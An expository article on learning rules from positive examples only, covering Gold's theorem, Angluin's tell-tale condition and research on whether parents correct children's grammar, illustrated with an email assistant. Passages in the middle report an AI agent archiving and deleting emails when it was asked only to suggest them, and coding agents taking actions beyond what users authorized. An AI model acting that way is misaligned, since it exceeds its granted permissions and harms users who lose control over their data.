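# Learning from positive examples alone and the no-negative-evidence problem

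## Why examples of what is allowed do not show what is forbidden

Learning from positive examples means working out a rule from items that fit it, without seeing any item marked as not fitting it. Some classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) learn this way, as do robots and software agents that pick up a task by watching a person perform it. Much of the research on how children acquire their first language assumes that they do too. The learner has to work out where the rule stops applying, but has only seen examples where it applies. Researchers who study child language call this the no-negative-evidence problem.

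Suppose a user wants her email assistant to tidy her inbox. Instead of writing instructions, she archives 20 emails while the assistant records what she does. All 20 are newsletters more than a month old. The assistant must now decide what it may archive while she is away. At least three rules fit the record: archive newsletters older than a month, archive any newsletter, or archive any email. Each rule allows everything the previous one does and more, so the 20 emails fit all three and don't eliminate any of them.

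### Too narrow and too broad

Suppose she would let the assistant archive any newsletter, but the assistant guesses that it may archive only old ones. If the 21st email she archives is a newsletter that arrived that morning, the assistant can tell that its guess was too narrow and widen it.

If the truth stays the same but the assistant guesses "any email", this morning's newsletter still fits the guess, and so do the 200 more she archives over the following months. The assistant is now also archiving emails from the tax office, but nothing she archives can ever count against its guess, because everything she is willing to archive is an email.

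Let *T* be the true set and *H* the guess. A positive example is a member of *T*, so it refutes *H* only if *H* leaves it out. If *H* contains all of *T* and something more, no positive example can show that the guess is too broad. Only a negative example that *H* wrongly includes can show this.

Steven Pinker's *Language Acquisition*, a textbook chapter from the mid-1990s, uses pairs of circles to show four ways a guess can differ from the truth. If the truth is "newsletters" and the assistant guesses "receipts", the circles are separate, and the first 20 emails, all old newsletters, refute the guess. If it guesses "anything older than a month", the circles overlap. That guess fits the 20 emails, but it wrongly includes old letters and misses this morning's newsletter. The guess can also lie inside the truth, as "old newsletters" does, or the truth can lie inside the guess. Positive examples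 can reveal the error in every case except the last.

The overlapping circles are still a problem, because a positive example can refute a guess without correcting it. Suppose the assistant has guessed "anything older than a month" and she archives this morning's newsletter, which refutes the guess. The easiest fix is "anything older than a month, and also newsletters", which covers all 21 emails and every future newsletter. But the new guess still wrongly includes her old letters. A positive example could reveal that the first guess left out recent newsletters, but none can reveal this remaining mistake, because positive examples show only what she does archive.

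Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, calls this sort of feedback one-sided because positive evidence accumulates and explicit correction never arrives, and adds that a wrong hypothesis cannot survive it indefinitely. That is true of a hypothesis that is too narrow, provided the missing items eventually turn up. But positive examples alone cannot rule out a hypothesis that is too broad. If only newsletters should be archived, the rule "archive any email" is wrong, yet every archived newsletter is consistent with it.

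A guess can also fit every example and be close to useless. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) mentions the extreme case, a rule that accepts everything. Such a rule agrees with any sample of positive examples but is wrong about every item outside the target. If newsletters make up a tenth of her mail, "archive any email" fits all 20 recorded examples but is wrong about nine of every ten incoming emails.

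Whether the 20 old newsletters count as evidence against a broader rule depends on how she picked them. If she was choosing from all her email and was happy to see any of it archived, a receipt would probably have turned up by now. But if she was working through a folder of newsletters from the oldest upwards, she would have archived the same 20 emails under any of the three rules. The record does not include her reasons for picking them.

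Guessing a narrow rule and widening it later works with three nested rules. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) sets out exact terms for what this involves. The *version space* is the set of all candidate rules that still fit the examples, and the *closure* is the set of items that every rule in the version space accepts. Here the version space holds three rules and the closure is "old newsletters". If one of the three rules is correct, the assistant can archive old newsletters without risk, but the examples don't settle whether it may archive anything else.

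The closure, meaning the emails that every candidate rule consistent with the examples would archive, depends on which rules are on the list of candidates. If the list includes "archive old newsletters from the 14 senders seen so far", the closure shrinks to old newsletters from those 14 senders. If every possible set of emails counts as a candidate, the closure shrinks to the 20 emails she has already archived, and the assistant avoids mistakes only by archiving nothing new. Staying within the closure is therefore useful only if the list of candidates is already sensible, and the assistant cannot have got that list from the 20 emails.

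### The terms

A *positive example* is an item the learner sees that belongs to the target set, such as a grammatical sentence or a permitted action. A *negative example* is an item the learner sees labeled as outside the target set. For a system learning which emails to archive, an email the user leaves in her inbox is not a negative example, because she may object to archiving it or may not have got round to it.

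*Direct negative evidence* is information from a teacher that a particular item is wrong or forbidden. A parent provides it by telling a child that nobody says "goed", and a user provides it by taking a letter back out of the archive and telling the assistant not to archive such things. *Indirect negative evidence* is an inference that something is excluded because it was absent where the learner would have expected it. If a user had 300 personal letters in her inbox all year and archived none of them, the assistant has some reason to think it shouldn't archive letters. It has no such reason if she received no letters. Vitányi and Chater (2017) point out in *Identification of Probabilities* that this inference is hard in general because, when a category applies in an unlimited number of situations, the learner will have met almost none of them, and it is not clear how to tell which absences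 are evidence of exclusion.

*Overgeneralization* means adopting a rule that admits items outside the target set. A child who takes "dog" to mean any animal has overgeneralized, and so has the assistant that settles on "any email." Vitányi and Chater observe that seeing more dogs will not falsify the child's idea.

A *demonstration* is a record of someone carrying out a task acceptably. Roboticists often use a stricter definition. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) defines it as a sequence of states and control actions that satisfies every constraint and whose cost exceeds the lowest achievable cost by no more than a stated proportion. This definition implies that the demonstrator was trying to do the task well, not just acceptably, which turns out to be useful.

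Finally, the *permitted set* contains all the actions an agent is allowed to take, whether or not anyone has demonstrated them. Demonstrated actions are usually a tiny part of this set, and the set of actions the agent is technically able to take is usually much larger.

### A permitted set is a language

Much of the theory concerns languages, but it can also apply to an inbox because "language" is defined so broadly. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains that a language can be the set of its grammatical sentences, so any set of finite strings formed from a fixed, finite alphabet is a language. The items don't have to be strings, either. Vitányi and Chater number the sentences and note that the same numbers could stand for images or for instances of a concept.

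Each email the assistant might meet can be treated as a string that is "grammatical" if she would let the assistant archive it. Her permitted set is then a language, the 20 archived emails are 20 of its sentences, and the three rules are three candidate languages. E. Mark Gold, whose 1967 theorem identified families of languages that no learner can master from positive examples alone, remarked that a learner who guesses too large a language will never find this out from the sample. The same is true of a learner who guesses too large a permitted set.

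If the assistant can do more than archive, each item has to pair an email with an action, and the assistant can also guess too broadly about which actions are allowed. The newsletter reader's 20 demonstrations fit "archive or delete any old newsletter", since nothing she did indicates that deleting is off limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents built on language models, begins with a similar mistake. A user called Emily asks her agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily has lost nothing important, but she never authorized the agent to do this. She gave an instruction and the newsletter reader gave demonstrations, but neither showed where permission ended. The paper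 also stresses that being able to delete the files in a workspace does not give an agent permission to delete them.

Johnson argues, against several earlier writers, that the difficulty comes from how the candidate languages relate to one another, not from the complexity of any one language. The same point applies to permissions. If there is only one candidate rule, the learner needs no examples. Even with infinitely many candidates, one example is enough if no two of them share an item. For instance, if every possible rule had the form "archive mail from this one sender", a single email would identify the rule. Learning becomes difficult when some candidates contain others. This is very often true of rules about what an agent may do, because people state them in categories that sit inside wider categories.

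The analogy between learning a grammar and learning what a user permits is imperfect. A user can withdraw a permission at any time, which no speaker can do to a rule of English grammar. Permission can also depend on what the agent has already done. Archiving one newsletter may be fine where archiving 5,000 in an hour is not. Treating each whole course of action as one example would address this, much as Chou and colleagues treat a robot's entire trajectory as one demonstration. But there are vastly more courses of action than single actions, so 20 demonstrations would cover an even smaller share of the possibilities. The learner in the theory also only guesses, while the assistant acts on its guesses.

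### Three routes to the same problem

Linguists, statisticians and the builders of agents have all run into this problem. Children have to go beyond the sentences they hear. In an example from *Preemption versus Entrenchment*, a paper on how children stop misusing verbs, a child who knows *The ball rolled* and *The man rolled the ball* can correctly get from *The vase broke* to *Daddy broke the vase*. The same step also leads to errors such as *Don't giggle me*, which Pinker cites. How children stop making such errors without reliable correction is a puzzle that linguists call Baker's paradox. In statistics, the problem comes from incomplete records. Hospitals list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely certify that a patient does not have it. Ecologists record where somebody saw an animal, and *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) stresses that the rest of the map is unlabeled,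 not truly negative. In robotics, Chou and colleagues try to recover constraints from safe demonstrations, because it is impractical to program in every constraint that a robot should obey across all its tasks. Written requests to coding agents also leave prohibitions unstated. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools explicitly prohibited 132 of the 143 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

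### What can stand in for a correction

Positive examples cannot rule out a guess that is too broad, so a learner that reliably avoids or abandons such guesses must rely on something else, such as a restricted set of hypotheses. If the makers of an email assistant exclude the hypothesis "archive any email", the assistant cannot adopt it by mistake, but it also cannot learn it from a user who wants everything archived.

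Assumptions about how the examples were chosen can also help decide between rules. Twenty old newsletters in a row are strong evidence for the narrow rule if she drew them at random from everything she would be glad to archive, but not if she was clearing out one folder.

Or the learner can assume something about the demonstrator's aims. This is where the tighter definition of a demonstration pays off for Chou and colleagues. If a demonstrator who wants to keep costs down takes an expensive route, and cheaper routes satisfied every constraint that the learner knows about, the cheaper routes must break a constraint that the learner does not know about. A user who wants an empty inbox, and who could select everything and archive it at a stroke, likewise has some reason for going through it one email at a time. (She may also just not know the shortcut.)

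A default rule decides in advance every case that the examples do not cover. Default-deny treats whatever the user has not permitted as forbidden, while default-allow treats whatever she has not forbidden as permitted.

Occasional corrections are themselves negative examples, though there are few of them. A learner can learn a lot from a well-placed one. When a user takes an email from her sister back out of the archive and tells the assistant not to touch it, the assistant can rule out the possibility that it may archive any email. No number of archived newsletters could have ruled that out. It is still unclear whether the assistant may archive this morning's newsletter.

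## Gold's theorem and Angluin's condition, 1967 to 1980

E. Mark Gold wanted a precise model of being "able to speak a language" so that he could study how a machine might learn to do so (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, 2007). His 1967 paper, *Language Identification in the Limit*, treats learning as a guessing game between a teacher and a learner. He proved that for some ordinary classes of languages, positive examples alone are not enough for any learner to win, however long it plays. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes can be learned from positive examples alone.

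### The game

The learner starts with a class of candidate languages, and the teacher picks one of them as the target. At each step, the teacher presents a sentence of the target, and the learner guesses which candidate is the target. The teacher may present the sentences in any order and repeat them any number of times, but every sentence of the target must appear at least once. Gold called such a sequence a *text*. The teacher never tells the learner whether a guess is right.

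The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some finite step on, it always gives the same correct answer. It may make any finite number of mistakes first, and it doesn't have to know when it has made the last one. A class is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever text the teacher chooses.

Gold also studied a version in which the teacher is an *informant*, who goes through every possible string and says whether it belongs to the target. If the learner has a numbered list of the candidates and can check which strings each one contains, it can now succeed by simply guessing the first candidate that agrees with every label so far. Suppose the target first appears as number 12. Each earlier candidate differs from the target on some string, and the informant eventually labels that string and rules the candidate out. After finitely many steps the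 learner reaches number 12 and stays there.

With a text, the same method can get stuck. If number 4 contains everything in number 12 and more, no example from number 12 will rule out number 4.

### A class that no learner can identify

The simplest case uses numbers instead of sentences. Let *S*ₙ be the set {1, 2, ..., *n*}. The class made up of exactly these sets, one for each *n*, is easy to identify from a text, because the learner can guess that the target runs up to the largest number seen so far. If the target is *S*₅, the number 5 eventually appears and the guess is right from then on.

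Now add one more candidate, the set **N** of all positive integers. No learner can identify this larger class. Johnson presents the proof as a strategy for a teacher who fits the text to the learner she wants to fool:

| Stage | What the teacher presents | She moves on once the learner guesses | If it never does, the learner fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, ... | {1} | {1} |
| 2 | 2, then 1 and 2 in turn | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
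| 3 | 3, then 1, 2 and 3 in turn | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| *n* | *n*, then 1 to *n* in turn | *S*ₙ | *S*ₙ |

If the learner never guesses {1, 2, 3}, the teacher stays at stage 3 and presents 1, 2 and 3 forever. Her sequence is a text for {1, 2, 3} because it contains each of those numbers and nothing else, so the learner has failed to identify that set.

If the learner never gets stuck, the teacher passes through every stage and her sequence contains every positive integer, so it is a text for **N**. But the learner guesses {1}, then {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3} and so on, so it never settles on **N**. In either case, the learner fails on some text for some target.

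A learner in this game is a function from the examples so far to a guess. The function determines its guesses on any sequence, and for each function there is a sequence that defeats it, so the teacher does not need access to the learner's thoughts.

One negative example changes this. The learner guesses **N** until the informant marks some number as outside the target. If that number is 9, then **N** is wrong and so is every *S*ₙ that contains 9. The target must be one of the eight sets from *S*₁ to *S*₈, and the learner can go back to guessing that the target runs up to the largest positive example so far. If the target is **N**, no negative example ever arrives and the first guess was right. The method needs the negative example only to show that the target stops somewhere, and it uses positive examples to find where.

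### Superfinite classes

Gold's theorem states that no learner can identify a *superfinite* class from arbitrary texts. A superfinite class contains every finite language over some alphabet and at least one infinite language. The class of *S*ₙ and **N** isn't superfinite, since it leaves out sets such as {2, 7}, so the proof above covers more classes than Gold's statement. Johnson notes that the proof needs only an endless chain of candidates, each containing the previous one and at least one more sentence, plus a candidate made up of exactly the sentences in the chain. Every superfinite class has such a chain. If the sentences of its infinite language are listed in some order, the chain consists of the set of the first sentence, the set of the first two, and so on.

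This rules out learning the classes that linguists and computer scientists use most. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize any *regular* language. Such a machine can be built to store any given finite list, so every finite language is regular, and so are some infinite ones, such as all strings of the letter *a*. The class of regular languages is therefore superfinite, and no learner can identify it from a text. The same is true of the *context-free* languages, whose rules can nest phrases inside phrases without limit, because they include all the regular ones.

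An informant makes both classes identifiable, along with the larger context-sensitive class. But Gold's learners were computer programs, and he showed that even with an informant, no program can identify the class of all languages for which some program decides membership. The learner has no usable list of those languages to work through.

### Tell-tales

After Gold's theorem, it was still unclear which infinite classes a learner could identify from a text. Angluin's answer uses *tell-tales*. A finite subset *D* of a language *L* is a tell-tale for *L* if no language *L'* in the class contains all of *D* and is a proper subset of *L* (*D* ⊆ *L'* ⊊ *L*). Once every member of *D* has appeared, the learner can guess *L* without the risk that the correct language is a proper subset of *L*.

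In the class from the proof, {*n*} is a tell-tale for *S*ₙ, because every candidate that contains *n* also contains all the numbers below it. But **N** has no tell-tale, because any finite set of positive integers has a largest member *m*, and *S*ₘ contains the whole set but is smaller than **N**. So a candidate smaller than **N** always fits the data, however many numbers the learner has seen.

For the email assistant with three nested rules, a single receipt is a tell-tale for "archive any email", because neither of the newsletter rules would allow archiving it. Every language in a finite class has a tell-tale. To build one, take each language in the class that is a proper subset of the target and include an item that the subset lacks. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't prevent an assistant with finitely many candidate rules from learning the right one, provided it waits for the tell-tale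 before guessing a broad rule.

No learner can identify a class without tell-tales. Shafer (2021) gives a proof in *Language Identification in the Limit*, a set of lecture notes with the same title as Gold's paper, using an idea Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975. If a learner can identify *L*, there is a finite run of examples from *L* after which no further examples from *L* can change its guess. Otherwise the teacher could always find examples that changed the guess, and by adding the next unused sentence of *L* each time, she could build a complete text for *L* on which the learner never settles. The sentences in that finite run, called a locking sequence, form a tell-tale. If a smaller candidate language contained them all, the teacher could present the locking sequence and continue with sentences from the smaller language, and the learner would keep guessing *L*.

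Because the learner is a program, it must also be able to find the tell-tales. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses that their existence is not enough. Angluin's full condition requires a procedure that takes any candidate's number and lists the members of its tell-tale one at a time. The procedure doesn't have to signal when the list is complete.

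Given such a procedure, the learner picks at each step the first candidate that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale members listed so far have all appeared. It eventually drops for good any wrong candidate that comes before the target. If the candidate's tell-tale includes a sentence outside the target, the procedure eventually lists that sentence, which never appears as an example, so the learner drops the candidate. If the whole tell-tale lies inside the target, the target cannot be a proper subset of the candidate, so it contains some sentence that the candidate lacks. The learner drops the candidate when the teacher presents that sentence.

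This learner can recover from a guess that is too broad, even though no example contradicts it. It might adopt a broad candidate after seeing the two tell-tale members listed so far, then abandon it when the procedure runs further and lists another member that is missing from the examples.

For some classes, a learner cannot avoid guessing too broadly along the way. Lange and colleagues describe a class that a program can identify, but not if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts that guess. The languages in this class depend on whether, and after how long, particular programs stop running, so a learner that never guessed too broadly would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. If the procedure lists each tell-tale and then stops, the learner can wait for the complete tell-tale and never overgeneralize. The difference hardly matters in Gold's game, which doesn't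 penalize early mistakes, but it would matter for an assistant that deletes emails based on its current guess.

### An infinite class that positive examples identify

Let *L*ᵢ be the set of all multiples of *i*, so that *L*₂ contains the even numbers and *L*₁ is **N** again. The class of all *L*ᵢ for positive integers *i* is infinite, its members are infinite, and many of them are subsets of others. A learner can still identify the class by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far.

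In Shafer's sample game, the teacher presents 6, 18, 60, 14 and 1002. The greatest common divisor is 6 after each of the first three examples, so this learner guesses the multiples of 6. It drops to 2 after 14 and stays there after 1002, so the learner now guesses the even numbers. If that is the target, the learner won't change its guess again. But the examples don't rule out **N** as the target, and in that case the learner will have to change its guess once more.

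The method works for every target *L*ᵢ. All the examples are multiples of *i*, so their greatest common divisor is also a multiple of *i*, and the guess never includes anything outside the target. The guess changes only when the divisor gets smaller. It becomes correct no later than when *i* itself appears, as it must in any text for *L*ᵢ.

This also shows that {*i*} is a tell-tale for *L*ᵢ. If *L*ⱼ contains *i*, then *j* divides *i*, so *L*ⱼ contains every multiple of *i* and cannot be a proper subset of *L*ᵢ. The set **N** belongs to this class too, but here it has the tell-tale {1}, because no other set in the class contains 1. The class that no learner could learn contained an infinite chain of growing sets leading up to **N**. In this class, any chain of growing sets must end, because each step to a larger set replaces the divisor with a smaller one, which can happen only finitely many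 times.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use the same class as an example and mistakenly say that it fails Angluin's condition. The tell-tale {*i*} shows that it meets the condition, but their theorems don't depend on this claim. They prove that a detector given only correct statements can decide whether a language model ever produces an incorrect one for exactly those classes that a learner can identify from positive examples. If the detector is also given incorrect statements labeled as such, it can succeed for any class whose languages it can list and check.

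The multiples have a property that Angluin called *finite thickness*, which means that each item belongs to only finitely many candidates. The number 12, for instance, belongs only to the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Finite thickness guarantees that every language has a tell-tale. Any one item of the language leaves finitely many rivals, and the tell-tale can consist of that item plus, for each smaller rival, an item that the rival lacks. Angluin proved that any class with this property is identifiable, provided a program can list its languages and decide what belongs to each. Some classes without the property are identifiable too. The class of all finite languages lacks it, since a given sentence belongs to infinitely many of them, but a learner can identify that class by guessing exactly the sentences it has seen.

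A small change to a class can make it unidentifiable. In Angluin's *pattern languages*, a pattern such as *axbx* stands for all strings made by replacing both *x*'s with the same non-empty string, so "acbc" and "addbdd" both fit. A pattern can't be longer than a string that fits it, so each string fits only finitely many patterns and the class is identifiable. This argument fails if *x* may also be empty. Whether the resulting class is identifiable remained open for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it isn't for alphabets of several sizes. Angluin's condition is still the standard test for such classes, and *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) applies it to another variant.

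### What the theorem does not show

Gold's theorem became famous among psychologists, one of whom recalled that it had a "chilling effect" on the field. Johnson found that many of those who cited it, on both sides of the debate over innate grammar, had misread it.

In Gold's sense, only a class of languages can be unlearnable, but some writers took his theorem to show that certain languages are too complicated to learn. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, for example, suggested in 1996 that relative clauses might make a language unlearnable.

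Others objected that Gold's learner had no biases, whereas children surely do. But the proof applies to every function from examples to guesses, however biased or forgetful. Suppose a learner guesses **N** but falls back to *S*ₘ, where *m* is the largest number seen, whenever 1,000 examples in a row bring nothing larger. This seems a sensible use of missing evidence, and the learner succeeds on every finite target. When the target is **N**, though, the teacher can present 1 and then repeat it 1,000 times, do the same with 2, and so on forever, so that the learner keeps falling back and never settles on **N**.

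Gold's theorem requires the learner to succeed on every text, including those that a hostile teacher has designed to mislead that particular learner. The proof depends on such texts, which no ordinary speaker would produce. A learner that can assume its examples are drawn at random from the target language has a much easier task.

The result even changes if the program generating the text is *primitive recursive*, which roughly means that it fixes the length of every loop before entering it. The learner can list all such programs and pick the first whose output matches the examples so far, just as it could go down a list of languages with an informant. Gold showed that the learner can then identify every language that any program can generate, provided it may answer with a program that generates the sentences. This result concerns how a program computes the order of the sentences, and Johnson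 sees no interesting psychological interpretation of it. *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016) misdescribes it as the proof breaking down when simple uses of a construction come before recursive ones.

Gold's criterion of success also differs from the one children meet. Johnson calls a class *acquirable* if almost any normal child in almost any normal setting will learn a given language in it, or something close enough, between the ages of one and five. He cites an estimate that this takes about 4.28 million sentences. Gold set no deadline, and he could hardly have added one, because if two candidate languages share a sentence, the teacher can repeat it until any deadline has passed. An assistant that had to choose between "newsletters" and "anything older than a month" after 20 emails would have the same problem if all 20 were old newsletters.

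In other respects Gold asked for more than children achieve, since his learner had to get the language exactly right. Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, treats exactness as one of many ways to measure how far a guess is from the target. He proves a condition that any learnable class must meet under every such measure, and Gold's theorem follows as a special case. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. For example, if a mistake about the number *k* counts for only 1/2ᵏ, the learner can get as close to **N** as we like by guessing *S*ₘ with *m* large enough, even though no *S*ₘ equals **N**.

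Another relaxation lets the learner make several guesses at once. With two guesses per step, a learner can always name both **N** and *S*ₘ, and so identify the class that defeated every single-guess learner. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) extends Angluin's condition to lists of any fixed length. For a list of *k* guesses, each language needs a finite subset such that any smaller candidate containing it meets the condition for *k* − 1 guesses. But a learner that names both **N** and *S*₅ has not settled whether 6 is allowed, so this is little help to an agent that has to act.

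Richer positive examples can also help. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues in which each sentence comes with a record of the steps a machine recognizing the language takes to accept it. With these records, a learner can identify classes of languages throughout the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of grammars that includes regular and context-free grammars.

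### Gold's own ways out

Gold knew of reports that children learn to speak without correction, and he saw that his result was hard to reconcile with them. One of the three explanations he suggested was that the class of possible human languages might be much smaller than existing models of syntax implied. Even if English is context-sensitive, it doesn't follow that every context-sensitive language could be someone's native language. Angluin's condition later made this suggestion precise by requiring that the languages in the smaller class have tell-tales the learner can find.

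Children might also receive negative examples that observers don't recognize. A child who asks for something and doesn't get the response she wanted may learn that she worded the request wrongly, even if nobody corrects her. Her evidence would then be closer to an informant than to a text.

Gold's remaining suggestion was that not every text can occur, which restricts what the teacher can present and keeps the class of languages large. If what children hear follows some regular order, or if certain strings would normally appear in certain contexts, a child could treat a string's absence as a negative example.

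### From the theorem to innate grammar

Nativists, who hold that children are born with substantial knowledge about language, preferred the first explanation. In its strongest form, their argument, as Johnson reconstructs it, starts with a child who has no restrictions on what she may guess. She could guess that her language is any finite list of sentences, or that it is generated by any of infinitely many open-ended grammars. Her candidates then include an infinite chain of ever-larger languages, along with their union, so no strategy can identify every candidate from positive examples, however general or ingenious it is and even if it keeps track of what she hasn't heard. Yet children do learn their languages without negative examples, so they must rule out many languages in advance. Since they need this restriction to learn a language, they can't have acquired it by learning one, and it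 must be innate.

The opening step is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that the restriction has to be large or elaborate. Removing the single set **N** from the class in the proof makes that class identifiable. Carroll gives an example closer to linguistics, using categorial grammars, in which each word has one or more types that determine what it can combine with. Even the most basic version allows too many languages for any one learner to identify from a text, but the class becomes learnable if each word may have only one type, a restriction known as rigidity.

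The claim that children learn their languages is more problematic because, Johnson argues, "learn" means something different there than in the theorem. Children acquire languages in the everyday sense, but the theorem doesn't show that this requires a restricted class of languages. If "learn" means identifying the language from every possible text, the theorem applies, but nobody has shown that children can do this, and it is easy to imagine texts from which no child could learn the language. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a correct result that doesn't prevent calculators from working well.

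This objection also weakens Johnson's case against the idea that children learn from missing sentences. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Fiona Cowie had proposed that children notice when sentences they expect don't occur. Johnson replies that this cannot help with Gold's problem, and he is right, because the theorem covers such learners too. But they fail only on texts like the one that presents each number a thousand times. Parents don't choose their sentences to defeat a particular child's learning strategy, so the proposal may still explain learning in the ordinary sense. Johnson accepts that it could solve the informal puzzle of how children avoid languages that are too large.

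A nativist could repair the argument by showing that general-purpose learners also fail to learn a language from a few years of ordinary speech. That would be a strong argument, but it would need evidence about actual speech and learners, which Gold's theorem doesn't provide.

The theorem also does not show where a restriction comes from, since nothing in Gold's model represents innateness. Even an innate restriction need not be specific to language. Clark (2002), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, grants that people have an inborn capacity for tree-like structures, in which phrases contain smaller phrases. But he points out that psychologists also use such structures to explain how people play chess, follow music and see, and denies that the capacity is specific to language in any meaningful sense.

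The remaining premise is that children learn language without negative examples. Gold's theorem describes the consequences of this premise, but only observation of parents and children can establish whether it is true.

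## Children's uncorrected errors and Baker's paradox, from 1970

Before 1970, most of the evidence on whether parents correct their children's grammar was anecdotal. The psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon then went through transcripts of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents. They looked at two ways a parent's reply could reveal that the child's sentence was ungrammatical. The parent might say "no" instead of "that's right", or might not understand the sentence. The second is much like the hidden negative evidence Gold had suggested.

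Parents were no more likely to approve of a grammatical sentence than an ungrammatical one, and ungrammatical sentences didn't confuse them more often. They mostly reacted to what the child meant. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995), which studied the same three children, gives the example of a child who said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" and got the answer "That's right."

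For years many researchers treated the matter as settled, although Brown and Hanlon had only shown that certain kinds of feedback were missing. Researchers need separate evidence to show whether feedback exists, whether children use it and whether they need it. Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) describe an influential argument that makes a claim about each: learners can't recover from wrong guesses without corrective feedback, children don't get the kind they would need, and they ignore feedback when they do get it.

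### What parents do when a child makes a mistake

Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, repeated the analysis with 40 mothers and their children, ten pairs at each age from two to five. They confirmed that mothers' explicit approval and disapproval did not depend on whether the child's sentence was grammatical. But mothers of two-year-olds were more likely to repeat what their child had just said if it was ungrammatical. The difference did not appear at ages three and four.

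Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, looked more closely at four mothers talking to their two-year-olds. Only about 3% of the mothers' immediate replies were explicit corrections, and these followed well-formed utterances at least as often as ill-formed ones. One mother was correcting a fact when her son said "orange juice" and she answered, "No. That one's not orange." Only one explicit response in the sample concerned anything other than meaning or truth, and it was praise for saying "please".

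Clarification questions were far more common, at 26% of replies, and they did follow ill-formed utterances more often than well-formed ones, but it is hard to see what a child could learn from them. When Ben said "hat," for example, his mother asked, "She has a hat on?" He could conclude that something had been unclear, but not whether he had left out a verb or an article, or whether his mother just hadn't been looking. When Demetras and colleagues asked six adults with a transcript to say what kind of error each reply responded to, they could do so reliably only for mispronunciations.

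This kind of feedback is also noisy, because parents repeat or query many grammatical sentences too. Suppose, for illustration, that a mother repeats 20% of her son's ungrammatical sentences and 10% of his grammatical ones. Each time she repeats a sentence, the odds that it is ungrammatical double, and each time she doesn't, they fall by a ninth. If the sentence is ungrammatical and he says it ten times, she will typically repeat it twice, which moves the odds from even to about 1.6 to 1. He would have to say it nearly 70 times before the odds reached 20 to 1.

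Marcus (1993) estimated in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* that a child would need to say exactly the same sentence at least 85 times before her parents' replies could make her reasonably sure that it was ungrammatical. Few children say any sentence that often while their parents listen. A child could do better by pooling the replies to similar sentences, but she would have to know which sentences share the same mistake. That is easy if she leaves out articles everywhere, but much harder if a rule works for most verbs and fails for a few, since pooling across verbs would mix the exceptions with the cases where the rule is right.

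Marcus also objected that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error, and that the correlation may be partly an artifact of how researchers sort the replies. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so when a parent repeats a child's sentence word for word, that sentence was almost certainly grammatical, even if the parent paid no attention to its grammar. This is a good reason not to describe parents as teachers, but it doesn't show that the correlation is useless to a child who notices it.

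The most favorable evidence for feedback comes from a narrower kind of reply, the reformulation, in which the adult puts what the child seems to have meant into the conventional form. Chouinard and Clark, in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (2003), followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free ones. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax at similar rates, and did so more often with younger children, who made more errors.

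Marcus's estimate of 85 repetitions applies to a child who has to infer from frequencies that something is wrong, so it doesn't carry over directly to reformulations. A reformulation puts the conventional form next to the child's own, and if she recognizes it as a correction, she could in principle learn from it at once.

Researchers still describe the evidence in different ways. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) cites Chouinard and Clark for the claim that caregivers rarely correct grammatical errors systematically. That is fair if "correct" means telling a child that she is wrong, but it leaves out Chouinard and Clark's main finding, that adults often respond to an error by supplying the right form.

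### Whether children use it

An anecdote that David McNeill published in 1966 shows that a child can be corrected repeatedly and still not fix the error. A boy said "Nobody don't like me." His mother told him to say "nobody likes me", and he repeated his own version. After eight rounds of this, he said "Oh! Nobody don't likes me", adding the "s" but keeping the double negative.

Chouinard and Clark found that children pay attention to reformulations. The children repeated the corrected words, picked up new information from the reformulations and rejected them when the adult had misunderstood. They also often began their next turn with "yeah" or "uh-huh", but this is weaker evidence. If a child says "Sun fall down" and her father asks, "The sun fall down?", "yeah" is a natural answer to his question and may have nothing to do with the missing "the".

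Morgan and colleagues call such a reply a *recast* and set out what a child would have to do to learn from it as a correction. She must notice that the adult's sentence is a near-copy of her own, take the difference as a correction and then change her grammar so that it no longer allows her version. Taking the difference as a correction would often be a mistake. If she says "He turned the light on" and her father answers "Yes, he turned on the light," he has recast a grammatical sentence. A child who treated every recast as negative evidence would start to give up grammatical sentences.

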